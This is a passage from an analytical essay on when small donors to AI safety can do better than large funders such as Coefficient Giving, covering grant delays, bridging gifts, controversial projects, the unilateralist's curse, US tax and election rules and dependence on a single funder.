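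These checks can also take more effort than they are worth. Mowshowitz advises people to do only as much research as the gift justifies when the amount is small for them. For small opportunities within their own field, the donation adviser's rule is to fund anything that seems great, unless they can imagine regretting it much more than burning the money. A donor who has worked with someone for two years and wants to give him $1,000 for computing time may only need to ask who else he has approached for funding.

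## Whether small donors are faster, and when speed matters

A researcher may tell a small donor that he has applied to a large funder and is still waiting. She could pay for his computing time this week, while the funder might take months. That gives her an advantage only if he would lose something by waiting.

### How long large funders take

The advocate of unhobbled donors wrote in 2026 that good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, but gave no data. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* gives somewhat lower figures for an ordinary grant. The investigation typically takes one to three months, and approval usually takes another week or two. After that, the median wait for payment in 2024 was 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 50 days for US universities and 76 days for universities abroad. So a US nonprofit would typically have its money two to four months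 after the investigation starts, and a foreign university after four to six months. For complex grants, the investigation alone takes four to six months.

Those figures leave out any time an applicant waits before someone starts on the application. Open Philanthropy said in 2024 that its field-building team aimed to decide on most open applications within eight weeks. Applicants could mark a request as urgent, but the team couldn't promise to meet their deadlines.

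The Survival and Flourishing Fund was slower. Its deadline this year was April 22, and it planned to announce decisions between September and November (Shapira, *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*). Applicants therefore faced a wait of roughly four to seven months unless they got one of the fund's early grants.

### Where the time goes

Grant rounds cause some of the delay. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a plan for a round every three months, with decisions two months after each deadline. Applicants would wait two to five months for a decision, with the longest wait for those who just miss a deadline. Money should follow within a month of the decision.

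Approval also takes time at Coefficient, where an investigator often needs senior staff to agree before starting and again before recommending the grant. An outside institution then usually does the legal checks and gives formal approval. This last step rarely changes the decision, since more than 99.5% of the grants that reach it are funded.

For a US charity, the legal check can only require looking it up in a government database. For a foreign nonprofit, it commonly takes 45 to 90 days, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, although some nonprofits already have a certificate that Coefficient can buy. Even for urgent payments, Coefficient often needs at least a week's notice. A donor who sends a foreign researcher $5,000 from her own bank account and claims no tax deduction can skip most of this, but she still has to obey sanctions law.

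Applications also wait because few people can assess them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, and that most of this money depends on very few advisers.

Small requests are especially poor value for those advisers, because some of the work is the same for every grant. Suppose a Coefficient employee needs ten hours for a grant of any size, and would otherwise move $15,000 an hour to projects 20% better than Coefficient's last dollar. Each hour then adds $3,000 of good, measured in last dollars, and ten hours add $30,000. A project that costs *S* dollars is worth the employee's time only if

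*S*(*r* − 1) > $30,000.

A $1 million project needs an *r* above 1.03, but a $10,000 project needs one above 4. If a small donor spends the same ten hours and her time is worth $50 an hour, the $10,000 project needs an *r* of only 1.05. So if its *r* is 2, the project is worth her time but not the employee's. The ten hours and the 20% are guesses, but a fixed cost is always a larger share of a small grant than of a large one.

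Applicants also have a fixed cost. A typical Coefficient investigation takes about 20 hours of the recipient's time. At $50 an hour, that is $1,000, or a tenth of a $10,000 grant.

### Other funders can be fast too

Coefficient can avoid some of these delays itself. Certain senior staff can recommend grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which, according to *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. In a call for founders that is probably for this project, Coefficient offers especially strong candidates a fast track to a short pitch meeting and says it aims to decide quickly.

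A large funder can also pay another organization to make small grants. BlueDot Impact's fast grants go to individuals and new projects. BlueDot planned to give about $4 million this year, but had given more than twice that by November 1. It had one person working on grants in the summer. If that was still true in the autumn, its roughly 1,250 grants got less than an hour and a half of staff time each, on average. If all of Coefficient's $25.6 million grant to BlueDot went to fast grants, it would fund about 3,500 more of the same average size.

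Manifund says it can process grants in days, though a project on its site must first attract a donor or regrantor. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists partly to fill urgent gaps. Neither they nor BlueDot seem to publish how long applicants typically wait.

Lightcone Commons was due to announce its first decisions by October 22. By November 14, it had announced on its website that it had settled the first round's grants, so it was at most about three weeks late. It also lets chosen people make grants without waiting for a round. Habryka's eventual goal is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks, but he expected few direct grants in the first round.

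Small funds can also be slow. In a comment on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant reported waiting more than four months and sending two emails without an answer, and someone from the fund apologised. The fund was in transition this summer and might have been paying late before it closed. The Transformative AI Fund doesn't seem to have published decision times yet.

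The speed advantage belongs mostly to people who can approve a grant alone, whether they are small donors, regrantors or employees with discretionary budgets. A small donor can still be a few days faster than the fast funders, and people she knows don't have to write an application. But she has to have the money available. If she gives only in December, a project that needs money in April will wait eight months. And a stranger with an urgent need may not know she exists.

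### What an early gift buys

If a large funder would pay for the whole project later, an early gift only gets the project its money sooner. Suppose a project needs $60,000 for a year's work and would do three times as much good per dollar as the funder's marginal grants. If it goes ahead, it does as much good as $180,000 of marginal grants. If it collapses before the grant arrives, the funder spends the $60,000 on marginal grants instead, so the collapse loses as much good as $120,000 of those grants would do.

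A small donor could give the project $10,000 now, enough for two months. Assume that her gift only keeps the project alive until the large grant arrives. She could have done $10,000 of good by deferring, so she breaks even if her gift lowers the chance of losing the project by about 8 percentage points, because 8% of $120,000 is about $10,000.

This is the same formula as for seed gifts, except that *q* is now the chance of loss that the gift removes. The table gives *m* for the same $60,000 grant and $10,000 gift at different values of *q* and *R*. In this example, *R* is 3.

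| Chance of loss removed | *R* = 1 | *R* = 1.5 | *R* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

For a project exactly at the funding bar, the gift is never worthwhile, because the funder can replace the project with another that is just as good. With an *R* of 1.5, the gift is worthwhile only if it lowers the project's chance of collapse by at least 33 percentage points.

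An early gift can also help a project that would have survived the wait, if the work does more good when it starts two months sooner. The $10,000 breaks even if the delay would have reduced the project's $180,000 value by about 5.6%. A delay might matter that much for research meant to influence a decision next spring, but this is less likely for a textbook.

The table makes the pessimistic assumption that the gift does nothing else. If the large funder reduces its grant by $10,000 and soon spends the savings elsewhere, every figure in the table goes up by 1, so a project at the bar has an *m* of 1, the same as deferring. But if the savings stay in Coefficient's reserves for two years, the lower figures are more accurate for now.

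The 8% figure also assumes that the large grant is certain. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, invited 101 full applications and funded 60 projects. An average applicant had about a 7.5% chance of a grant, so a $10,000 bridging gift would exceed the $9,000 expected value of a $120,000 grant, even if the project were sure to collapse without the gift. A shortlisted project had about a 59% chance of a grant, so the gift would break even if it removed a 14% chance of collapse.

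### When a bridging gift makes sense

Someone changing careers may have to choose before a foundation can answer. Suppose an engineer has a job offer that expires in ten days, and Coefficient expects to decide on his safety project in two months. If he can't go without pay for that long, $10,000 from a small donor might easily raise his chance of doing the project by 30 percentage points. But if Coefficient turns him down, he will have neither its grant nor the job, so the donor should make sure he understands how likely that is.

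Events also have deadlines. A grant that arrives in June is too late for a workshop in May, but a $3,000 deposit from a small donor may be enough to keep the venue while a larger funder decides. If no large funder can decide in time, the small donor is paying for something large funders would never have funded, and *m* is the workshop's value per dollar compared with that of the large funders' last dollar.

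An organisation can lose staff in a gap between grants, because a researcher whose salary stops for two months may take another job. Coefficient investigates again before renewing a grant, though sometimes faster than the first time. If a grant is restricted to a project, the recipient can't simply save leftover money for the next gap, because it has to return the money at the end of the grant or ask for an extension.

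Once Coefficient has conditionally approved a grant, the money almost always arrives, so a loan may be enough to cover the wait. But a recipient can't normally use the grant for costs from before its official start date, so the recipient needs either another way to repay the loan or an agreed start date early enough to cover those costs.

Some institutions have built bridging into their funding rounds. At Lightcone Commons, if someone gives a project $10,000 early and the next round awards it money, the first $10,000 goes back to that person's grant budget and can bridge another project. A small donor acting alone usually gets no such refund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes early grants and counts them towards what its evaluators later recommend. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that early grants in 2025 exceeded the later recommendations by $590,000,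 under 2% of what the fund gave that year.

### The cost of going first

Lightcone observes on its website that nonprofit funders all want to go last, because someone else may pay if they wait. A small donor who hurries makes it easier for them to wait. If she gives $10,000 to a project one week before Coefficient would have funded it, and Coefficient reduces its grant by the same amount, the project gets the money one week sooner and Coefficient keeps $10,000. She may also have skipped checks that would have changed her mind.

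She can avoid much of this by asking when the funder expects to decide and what would happen if the project waited until then. If the funder expects to decide in a week and waiting would make little difference to the project, she should wait.

She can also promise to cover two months of the engineer's costs only if Coefficient hasn't paid by March 1. If he trusts her, he can turn down the other job today. If the grant is certain to come but has a 40% chance of coming late, her promise costs $4,000 on average, and it breaks even if it lowers the chance of losing the project by about 3 percentage points. She has to keep the $10,000 available until March.

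## Whether freedom to fund controversial work is an advantage

Some projects may never get money from a large funder because the funder has ruled out their kind of work. For example, a foundation may not want its name connected with a group that organises protests for a halt to AI development, even if the group has a good leader and a sensible budget. Hardly anyone will notice if a schoolteacher gives the group $500.

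### Why controversy costs a large funder more

Shulman argued in 2016 that a grant to the protest group does the same good whoever makes it, but a scandal also damages the funder's other work, and a large funder has far more of that to damage. Its senior managers may lose weeks to the controversy, its staff may lose morale, and other organisations may become wary of it. Karnofsky had made a similar point about Open Philanthropy, where every grant reflected on all of the twenty-odd people who worked there. Controversy over a grant in one cause can also harm the funder's work in another. Shulman imagined a foundation that pays for critical study of religious texts and so offends the religious leaders whose help it needs on another policy.

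Suppose a grant of *S* dollars does *r* times as much good per dollar as the funder's last dollar. It has a chance *c* of causing a scandal that would make the funder's other giving less effective by a fraction *d* for a year. If the funder gives *G* dollars a year, the grant is worth making only if

*S*(*r* − 1) > *c* × *d* × *G*.

The table applies this to a $20,000 grant with an *r* of 3, so the left side is $40,000. It assumes *c* and *d* are both 1%. These figures are invented, and only the differences between the rows matter.

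| Funder's giving per year | Expected cost of a scandal | Worth making the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100,000 | No |
| $50 million | $5,000 | Yes |
| $20,000 | $2 | Yes |

The billion-dollar funder would need an *r* above 6 to make this grant, but only above 1.1 to make a $1 million grant with the same risk. Bigger grants probably attract more attention, but a large funder still has more reason to avoid small controversial grants than large ones.

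A large funder may be blamed for controversial grants even if an independent regrantor chooses them. In the discussion under Open Philanthropy's post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), Moskovitz wrote that he had once proposed giving a lump sum to such a regrantor, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made a grant for unrelated work to a group that supported Boudin in later years. Many people in the city still blame Moskovitz for Boudin, even though Moskovitz hadn't voted for him, and a public clarification helped only a little.

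### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving several areas of work, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that it had expanded too fast, that its leaders didn't have time to engage with so many causes, and that they wanted to focus on strategies they believed in more. It also said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It expected to miss significant opportunities and hoped other donors would take some of them.

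Good Ventures didn't publish a list, but commenters named work on wild animals, invertebrates, gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems deserve moral concern). In its post, Open Philanthropy mentioned only digital minds, as an area its staff had wanted to explore.

Many commenters concluded that Moskovitz was worried about bad publicity. He seemed to agree at one point, but later withdrew the remark because he thought readers had misunderstood it, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. He wrote that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame". He also cited limits on "energy, attention, stress, political influence", and said he had made cuts where he saw "low conviction + highest pain potential". Pain potential is a reason for someone else to fund the work, but low conviction is a reason to doubt it, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to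 a particular cut.

But he also said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the community around the forum LessWrong, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value). A small donor who doesn't mind the association could find good projects there that he had given up for reasons other than their value.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, said that Open Philanthropy could no longer fund it. He thought the policy was really a blacklist of certain methods, associations and conclusions. Habryka had a stake in this, but Moskovitz partly accepted his description. Moskovitz said he had first tried to deal with problems individually, but couldn't predict when making a grant what would cause trouble, so he ruled out broad categories instead.

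If a funder excludes a whole category of work, its refusal is weaker evidence against any single project in that category, because it may never have assessed that project. A small donor considering the project is then more like someone who has found a project the funder never saw.

The cuts also affected grants that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to make. One critic predicted that the staff would say they could no longer make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, and called the change huge. Open Philanthropy accepted "non-trivial" but replied that "huge" was a matter of judgement.

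Some of this has since changed. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) described a major shift towards more work for other funders as Good Ventures approached its intended level of spending. A project that Good Ventures refuses may therefore still get money from another funder that Coefficient Giving advises. An October 2025 update to *An update from Good Ventures* said the foundation was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as research on the long-term future, case by case.

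Moskovitz's money has also begun to reach projects that Coefficient doesn't choose, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Habryka's Lightcone Commons. A small donor who relies on the 2024 list may therefore be trying to fill a gap that Moskovitz is already helping to fill.

### Public advocacy and campaigns for a pause

In January 2025, Todd reported that Good Ventures had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation. The October update fits his account, since it implies that Good Ventures had been limiting its support for right-of-centre policy work. Todd's estimate of how much higher the funding bar was in the areas Good Ventures had left predates that update, and may now be too high for these think tanks.

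The evidence on public advocacy is weaker. The advocate of unhobbled donors claimed that large funders' concern for their reputations rules out some of the most important opportunities, such as public movement-building, groups that represent workers or religious communities, and efforts to build relationships with Washington think tanks. The donor who reviews AI policy groups each year thinks that most big funders dislike advocacy about extinction risk, and he listed PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to frontier AI development, among the groups short of money. Both claims come only from these critics, and neither critic gave an example of Coefficient rejecting such a group to protect its own reputation. A funder might also turn down a protest group because it doesn't think protests work.

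Outsiders can easily undercount what Coefficient funds. Another critic searched its grants database in 2026 and reported that only three of 158 grants from 2025 appeared to be for policy work. A commenter named five more, each worth over $1 million, including grants to the research group GovAI and the Center for a New American Security. The critic admitted that searching for the word "policy" was not very robust, but replied that the main concern was lobbying organisations and that all five recipients were charities. The law partly explains the gap in funding for lobbying organisations.

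Coefficient has paid for political advocacy at least once. The same critic found that it granted $3 million in August 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan advocacy group that can lobby freely. The critic guessed that the group's bipartisanship had made it acceptable.

Coefficient isn't the only large funder. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match up to $1.3 million in donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a global ban on building superintelligence. It also offered up to $900,000 for Palisade Research, which builds demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities for policymakers. A small donor who supports such groups has to compare her gift with both what this fund would have done and Coefficient's last dollar. Small donors also can't give to every such group. ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent extinction from AI, was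 accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more when the critic wrote about it this year.

### Four reasons for a refusal

A large funder may turn down a controversial project to protect its reputation, or because it disagrees with the project's strategy, doubts the people running it, or expects the project to do harm. The refusal clearly leaves a good opportunity for someone else only if the funder was protecting its reputation.

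When the disagreement is about strategy, a small donor needs her own reason to think the funder is wrong. The donor who reviews policy groups looked for such a reason to fund protests. He had given to PauseAI US based on some vague arguments, then examined the research and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help. But the best studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones. The evidence on disruptive protests was mixed, so he remained sceptical of Stop AI, which uses more disruptive tactics. A cautious foundation might avoid both groups for the same reason, but he thinks only PauseAI US is worth funding.

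Doubts about people are harder to discover, because funders usually keep them private. An applicant whom funders distrust may sincerely believe that they rejected him because his ideas were too bold. If he tells a small donor this, she may see the rejections as an opportunity when they should have made her cautious.

Suppose a small donor knows only that a large funder has refused a controversial project. The table gives an invented probability for each possible reason for the refusal, and the *m* of a gift if that reason is the true one.

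| Reason for the refusal | Chance | *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | 3 |
| Disagreement about strategy | 30% | 1 |
| Doubts about the people | 20% | 0.3 |
| Expected harm | 10% | −5 |

Her average *m* is 1.06, barely better than deferring, even though reputation is the most likely reason. The average rises to 1.73 if she can rule out expected harm, but only to 1.25 if she can rule out only doubts about the people. She should therefore check for harm first, although it is the least likely of the four reasons.

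One way to tell whether a funder is protecting its reputation or expects a grant to do harm is to ask if it would be glad to see someone else pay. A funder protecting its reputation can say yes without giving its reasons, while one that expects harm will say no or hesitate. Good Ventures in effect said yes in 2024, when it hoped other donors would take up the work it was leaving, although it was referring to whole areas, not particular groups.

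### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten careful donors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that all ten turn it down is 0.9^10, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 65%, compared with 10% with a single donor.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If *N* people can each start something harmful, and each has an independent chance *p* of wrongly approving it, the chance that it happens is

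1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

A harmful project can get funded even if no donor is selfish or biased towards action. In the example, the nine donors who judge the project correctly can't stop the tenth from funding it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives a historical case. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

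For donors, the danger depends on how much the project costs. If a harmful project costs $5,000, one mistaken donor can fund it alone. If the project needs money from any three of the ten, the chance that it goes ahead falls from 65% to about 7%. Small donors are therefore most likely to cause this kind of harm by funding cheap projects, which are also where they have the best chance of doing better than a large funder.

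The 65% figure also holds only if the donors make their mistakes independently. If all ten follow the same adviser, they will all be right or wrong together, and the project has only a 10% chance of getting money.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues proposed three ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. In the first, everyone who could act shares what they know. A donor could tell a large funder what she plans to support and ask what she has missed. But this takes time, people may still disagree afterwards, and some information is dangerous to share.

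The second is for each person to assume that she is the most optimistic of the group and ask whether the project still looks good. In one version of the model, the true values of projects and people's errors in judging them are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If two people could fund a project, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Few donors could do this calculation for a real grant, but they can demand a wider margin when many others could have funded a risky project and haven't.

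The third option is to let the group, or one of its members, decide. Each person can still believe that the project is good but agrees not to act alone. In the model, any rule that leaves the decision to one person would work, even an arbitrary one such as always choosing the tallest. A more sensible version for small donors might be an agreement among five friends in the field that none of them will fund a risky project unless at least three approve.

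These precautions are unnecessary for many gifts. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gave the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Similarly, if a donor funds a mistaken theoretical paper, other researchers can usually ignore it. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small risks of disaster, and that future AI combined all three. A donor should be much more careful about funding the publication of a method that also makes AI systems more dangerous, because nobody can take it back once it is public.

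### When a few funders agree too easily

A group can also be too cautious. Bostrom and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cases where any one person can block a good project. The most pessimistic person then decides, so each member should be slower to object.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that universal conformity might not have done more good than harm in the past. They gave Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, the secret US government history of the Vietnam War, as an example of a beneficial unilateral act. The essay adds that people already have many reasons to conform, including loyalty to friends and fear of punishment, so a further rule could make them too cautious.

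A comment on the essay pointed out that if 90% of people take their opinions from one guru, a majority will always agree with the guru, but their agreement adds almost nothing to the guru's judgement. The point applies well to AI safety funding. Suppose three funders each have a 30% chance of wrongly refusing a good project. If they judge independently, all three will refuse it only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same adviser, all three will refuse it 30% of the time, and the applicant can't tell from the refusals whether the funders judged independently.

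Small donors can correct that kind of mistake if they think independently. If ten of them each had a 30% chance of recognising the good project, at least one would do so 97% of the time. But adding donors makes both good and harmful projects more likely to get money. The extra freedom is worth having if the harmful ones are rare or easy to reverse. If it would take fifty good projects to repair the damage from one harmful one, ten careful donors might do more good by acting as a group.

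Another commenter suggested that people should think unilaterally and act multilaterally. A small donor could do this by forming her own opinion before asking what the large funders think, and then funding a project that could do serious harm only if someone who doesn't rely on the same adviser agrees.

### Harm to the rest of the field

The formula for the protest grant included only damage to the funder's own giving, not harm to others working on AI safety. If the protest becomes hostile or violent, politicians may become less willing to meet anyone in the field, including people with no connection to the protest group.

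If the earlier $20,000 gift, with an *r* of 3, had a 1% chance of causing a scandal that made the whole field's spending 0.5% less effective for a year, the expected loss would be about $93,000. This is because funders' forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, so the scandal would cost about $9.3 million. The gift does $60,000 of good, measured in last dollars, so *m* is about −1.6. The donor's small size hardly affects this result.

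A billionaire's support for a protest group can become a news story, but a schoolteacher's does not. If most of the risk of scandal comes from the funder's identity, and the chance of a scandal is only 0.1% when the schoolteacher pays, the expected loss is about $9,000 and *m* is about 2.5. But if the risk comes from what the protesters do, it is the same whoever pays. So a small donor's freedom is worth most when the work itself is unlikely to embarrass anyone and only the large funder's name would make it a story.

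Outsiders often treat separate funders as one group. In the discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that having Bankman-Fried's foundation as another funder hadn't protected Moskovitz's own reputation, and that people saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. A commenter noted that news articles still linked Lightcone's event venue to effective altruism, even though Open Philanthropy wasn't funding it. The commenter doubted that the movement could have both more funders and better publicity, because new funders might be less careful. Moskovitz replied that spreading risky work among several funders reduces some of the risks some of the time.

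People also disagree about which work harms the field. One commenter argued that most of the bad press over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping. Habryka thought unusual research had helped attract Tallinn and other wealthy donors, and that dropping it would lose the field money and respect. Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these donors depended on his support for such work, and he thought a different approach might have attracted a much larger coalition. Nobody had measured either effect. A small donor who includes harm to the field in her estimate should also include possible benefits, although both will be guesses.

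### Whether small donors escape the cost

A small donor has little other giving to put at risk, but funding controversial work could harm her career. Suppose she works on AI policy in government, and her work does as much good in a year as $200,000 of a large funder's last dollars. If a $2,000 gift to a protest group has an *m* of 3, it does $4,000 more good than deferring would. A 2% chance that the gift makes her lose a year of that work cancels the gain. The schoolteacher can make the same gift without this risk. The people who know most about controversial projects often work in the field, so they may be among those who risk the most by funding them.

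A donor could make some gifts anonymously, but donations to US political committees generally become public, and a future employer may search for them. An anonymous donor also can't lend her name to a cause. The advocate of unhobbled donors wanted people to back campaigns publicly, because a confident, named supporter makes a cause look more credible and attracts other donors.

The recipient can suffer as well. The critic who counted Coefficient's policy grants believed that Bankman-Fried's support had almost certainly hurt Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress. A $1,000 gift from an unknown person is much less likely to do this. But even a small gift may hurt the recipient if the donor has a long record of inflammatory posts or works for a company that the recipient criticises. She can ask the recipient before giving whether her name would cause a problem.

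## Legal limits on large funders, and recipients who need independent money

A foundation has to follow tax law even if it stops worrying about bad publicity. Moskovitz and Tuna do much of their giving through the Good Ventures Foundation, which Good Ventures' *Governance* describes as a private foundation. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit that usually gets its money from one family or company. It has to follow stricter rules than a public charity, which normally gets its money from many sources.

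The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charges private foundations a penalty tax on several kinds of spending. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying, most attempts to influence elections, and some grants to individuals. It also lists grants to most organizations other than public charities, unless the foundation supervises how they use the money. Individuals who spend their own money on the same things don't owe this tax.

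### What a foundation has to do

A friend can send $3,000 to the researcher who needs it for rent while she finishes a paper. Todd noted in 2021 that US donors can make gifts like this tax-free up to a lifetime limit, which was then $12 million.

According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, a foundation must get IRS approval for its grant-making procedure before it makes grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes. The foundation ordinarily has to choose recipients objectively from a reasonably large group, and the people choosing must not stand to benefit from the choice. It also has to plan to collect reports on what the recipients did.

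These rules are less of an obstacle than they sound. According to an IRS training text, one approval covers all later grants unless the foundation changes its procedure significantly, so the burden per grant is small for a foundation that makes hundreds. A foundation can also fund an organisation that chooses the individuals itself, as BlueDot does with its fast grants. The IRS doesn't count this as a grant from the foundation to an individual, as long as the foundation doesn't earmark the money for anyone or control the selection. But a foundation can't easily do what the friend did, which was to help one person because she already knew her.

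Private foundations have to do more work when they fund groups that aren't public charities. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* says that extra rules, called expenditure responsibility, generally apply to grants to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, other private foundations and groups without recognised charitable status. The foundation has to look into the group's history and managers before it pays. An officer of the group signs a promise to keep records, report every year and repay anything the group doesn't spend on the agreed purpose. The foundation then reports the grant to the IRS. One foundation left a grant off its annual return and corrected the mistake after the deadline, and the IRS ruled that it still owed tax on the grant.

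This is routine for a $1 million grant, but not for a $5,000 grant to a student group with no legal status. If an hour of a Coefficient employee's time is worth $3,000, as in the earlier example, two hours of paperwork would cancel the gain from that grant at an *r* of 2.

The group also has to promise not to spend the grant on lobbying or elections. A foundation could therefore pay a 501(c)(4) to study a bill, but not to ask senators to vote for it. Grants to public charities are less restricted, because these charities can do a limited amount of lobbying. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* gives the example of a charity that tells a foundation it does a little lobbying on mental health laws. The foundation can still give it general support, and owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on that lobbying, as long as the foundation didn't earmark the money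 for it. Nonpartisan research is also excepted, so a private foundation can pay for a great deal of AI policy work.

### When a refusal is a choice

Coefficient can also use entities that aren't private foundations. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, the Good Ventures Foundation and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund as sources of the grants its staff recommend. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so it can pay for lobbying. Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an AI-compiled summary of the fund's 2024 tax filing, reports 29 grants totalling $16.8 million, about half the previous year's total. The summary may contain errors, and it doesn't show how much of the money went to AI.

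Moskovitz and Tuna also have billions of dollars of their own outside the foundation, which they can give to a lobbying group, a friend or a candidate under the same rules as anyone else. Early this year Moskovitz gave $10 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks him by name.

If Coefficient turns down a lobbying group, it probably does so by choice. The foundation can't legally spend its billions on lobbying, and donations to the Action Fund aren't tax-deductible. But a funder with this much money outside the foundation could still pay for lobbying.

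The critic who counted Coefficient's policy grants argued that legal barriers leave 501(c)(4) groups especially short of money. By the critic's count, the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent $310,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, while the AI industry spent over $100 million. The donor who reviews AI policy groups each year replied that most of the 501(c)(3) advocacy groups he knows are also short of money, though foundations can legally fund them. If he is right, the law explains only a small part of the shortage, and a small donor still has reason to ask why large funders with other ways to give haven't used them.

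Small donors accept many of the same limits if they want a tax deduction. They get one for giving to a charity or a donor-advised fund, but not for giving to a friend, a lobbying group or a candidate. If a donor saves 24% in tax on gifts to charity, a gift to her friend has to do about 1.32 times as much good per dollar to match a gift to charity. Someone who doesn't itemise deductions usually loses much less by giving to a friend.

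### Caps on a single gift

Legal caps on gifts to candidates are much harder for a rich donor to get around. The limit for 2025–2026 was $3,500 per candidate per election, according to the US Federal Election Commission (FEC)'s *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 across the two, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025).

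A billionaire who has given a candidate the $7,000 maximum can add to that only by persuading other people to give. If a candidate hopes to raise $350,000 from people who care about AI safety, she needs 50 of them to give the maximum or 700 to give $500 each. How much wealth they have beyond what they give hardly matters. In the formula, *f* is 0 for a donor's gift if wealthy supporters have already given all they can, so *m* equals *r*.

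The remaining quantity, *r*, is hard to estimate. An adviser to AI safety donors estimated that gifts to politicians and political committees are roughly five times as valuable as gifts to the best 501(c)(4)s, but the critic who passed on this estimate hadn't verified it. Rich people and companies can also give unlimited sums to super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates. According to the critic, Meta is spending $65 million on super PACs this year to elect state officials who are friendly to AI. Such spending only partly substitutes for gifts to candidates, because candidates can't control it, but it makes a gift of a few thousand dollars less decisive.

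US tax law also encourages charities to find many donors, though less strictly. To remain a public charity, a nonprofit generally has to pass a public support test. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* says one version of the test requires at least a third of the nonprofit's support over five years to come from the general public. A charity that falls short may still qualify with at least 10% if other facts show it serves the public.

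*The Public Support Test*, a guide for nonprofit leaders and accountants, explains that a gift counts as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support. If a charity received $5 million over five years, including $4 million from one private foundation, only $100,000 of the foundation's money would count. Even if the other $1 million all came from small donors, the charity would have 22% public support. The small donors would have to give about $1.83 million for it to reach a third. Each extra dollar from them would then let the charity accept about $2.19 more from the foundation while staying at a third.

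The test is not a strong argument for small gifts, because funders and charities can often work around it. The 2% limit doesn't apply to gifts from government bodies or other publicly supported organisations, so a large funder can often avoid it by giving through a public charity or a donor-advised fund. A charity that misses the one-third mark for one year can rely on the previous year's result, and after that it can try the 10% test. Shulman thought these legal questions generally mattered less than the other problems of having a single funder. He added that a funder with this problem has a good reason to offer to match small donations.

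### Depending on one funder

A policy group that gets $900,000 of its $1 million budget from one foundation may say nothing about serious mistakes it finds in another project the foundation supports, even if the foundation would have welcomed the criticism. If the group publishes a report praising the foundation's favourite bill, opponents can say the foundation paid for the conclusion.

Shulman described several versions of this problem in 2016. Scientists may choose work that impresses the grantmaker over work they think is better. Advocates may look like the hired voice of one rich person. Having several funders helps with both problems, and the funders' biases may partly cancel out. Dependence also makes it awkward for a funder to withdraw, because people may lose their jobs and the group may collapse. The funder may therefore keep supporting a group it no longer thinks is worth the money.

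Some organisations limit how much they depend on a large funder. GiveWell (2017, updated December 2025) says that support for its operations from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures can't exceed 20% of its operating expenses. Other donors have to cover at least 80%, however good Coefficient thinks GiveWell's research is.

Open Philanthropy set itself a looser limit. It wrote that it typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's funding, so that the organisation wouldn't be too fragile. Coefficient probably makes exceptions for new organisations. Resolution, for example, seems unlikely to quickly find another $160 million to match Coefficient's commitment.

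### The implied match

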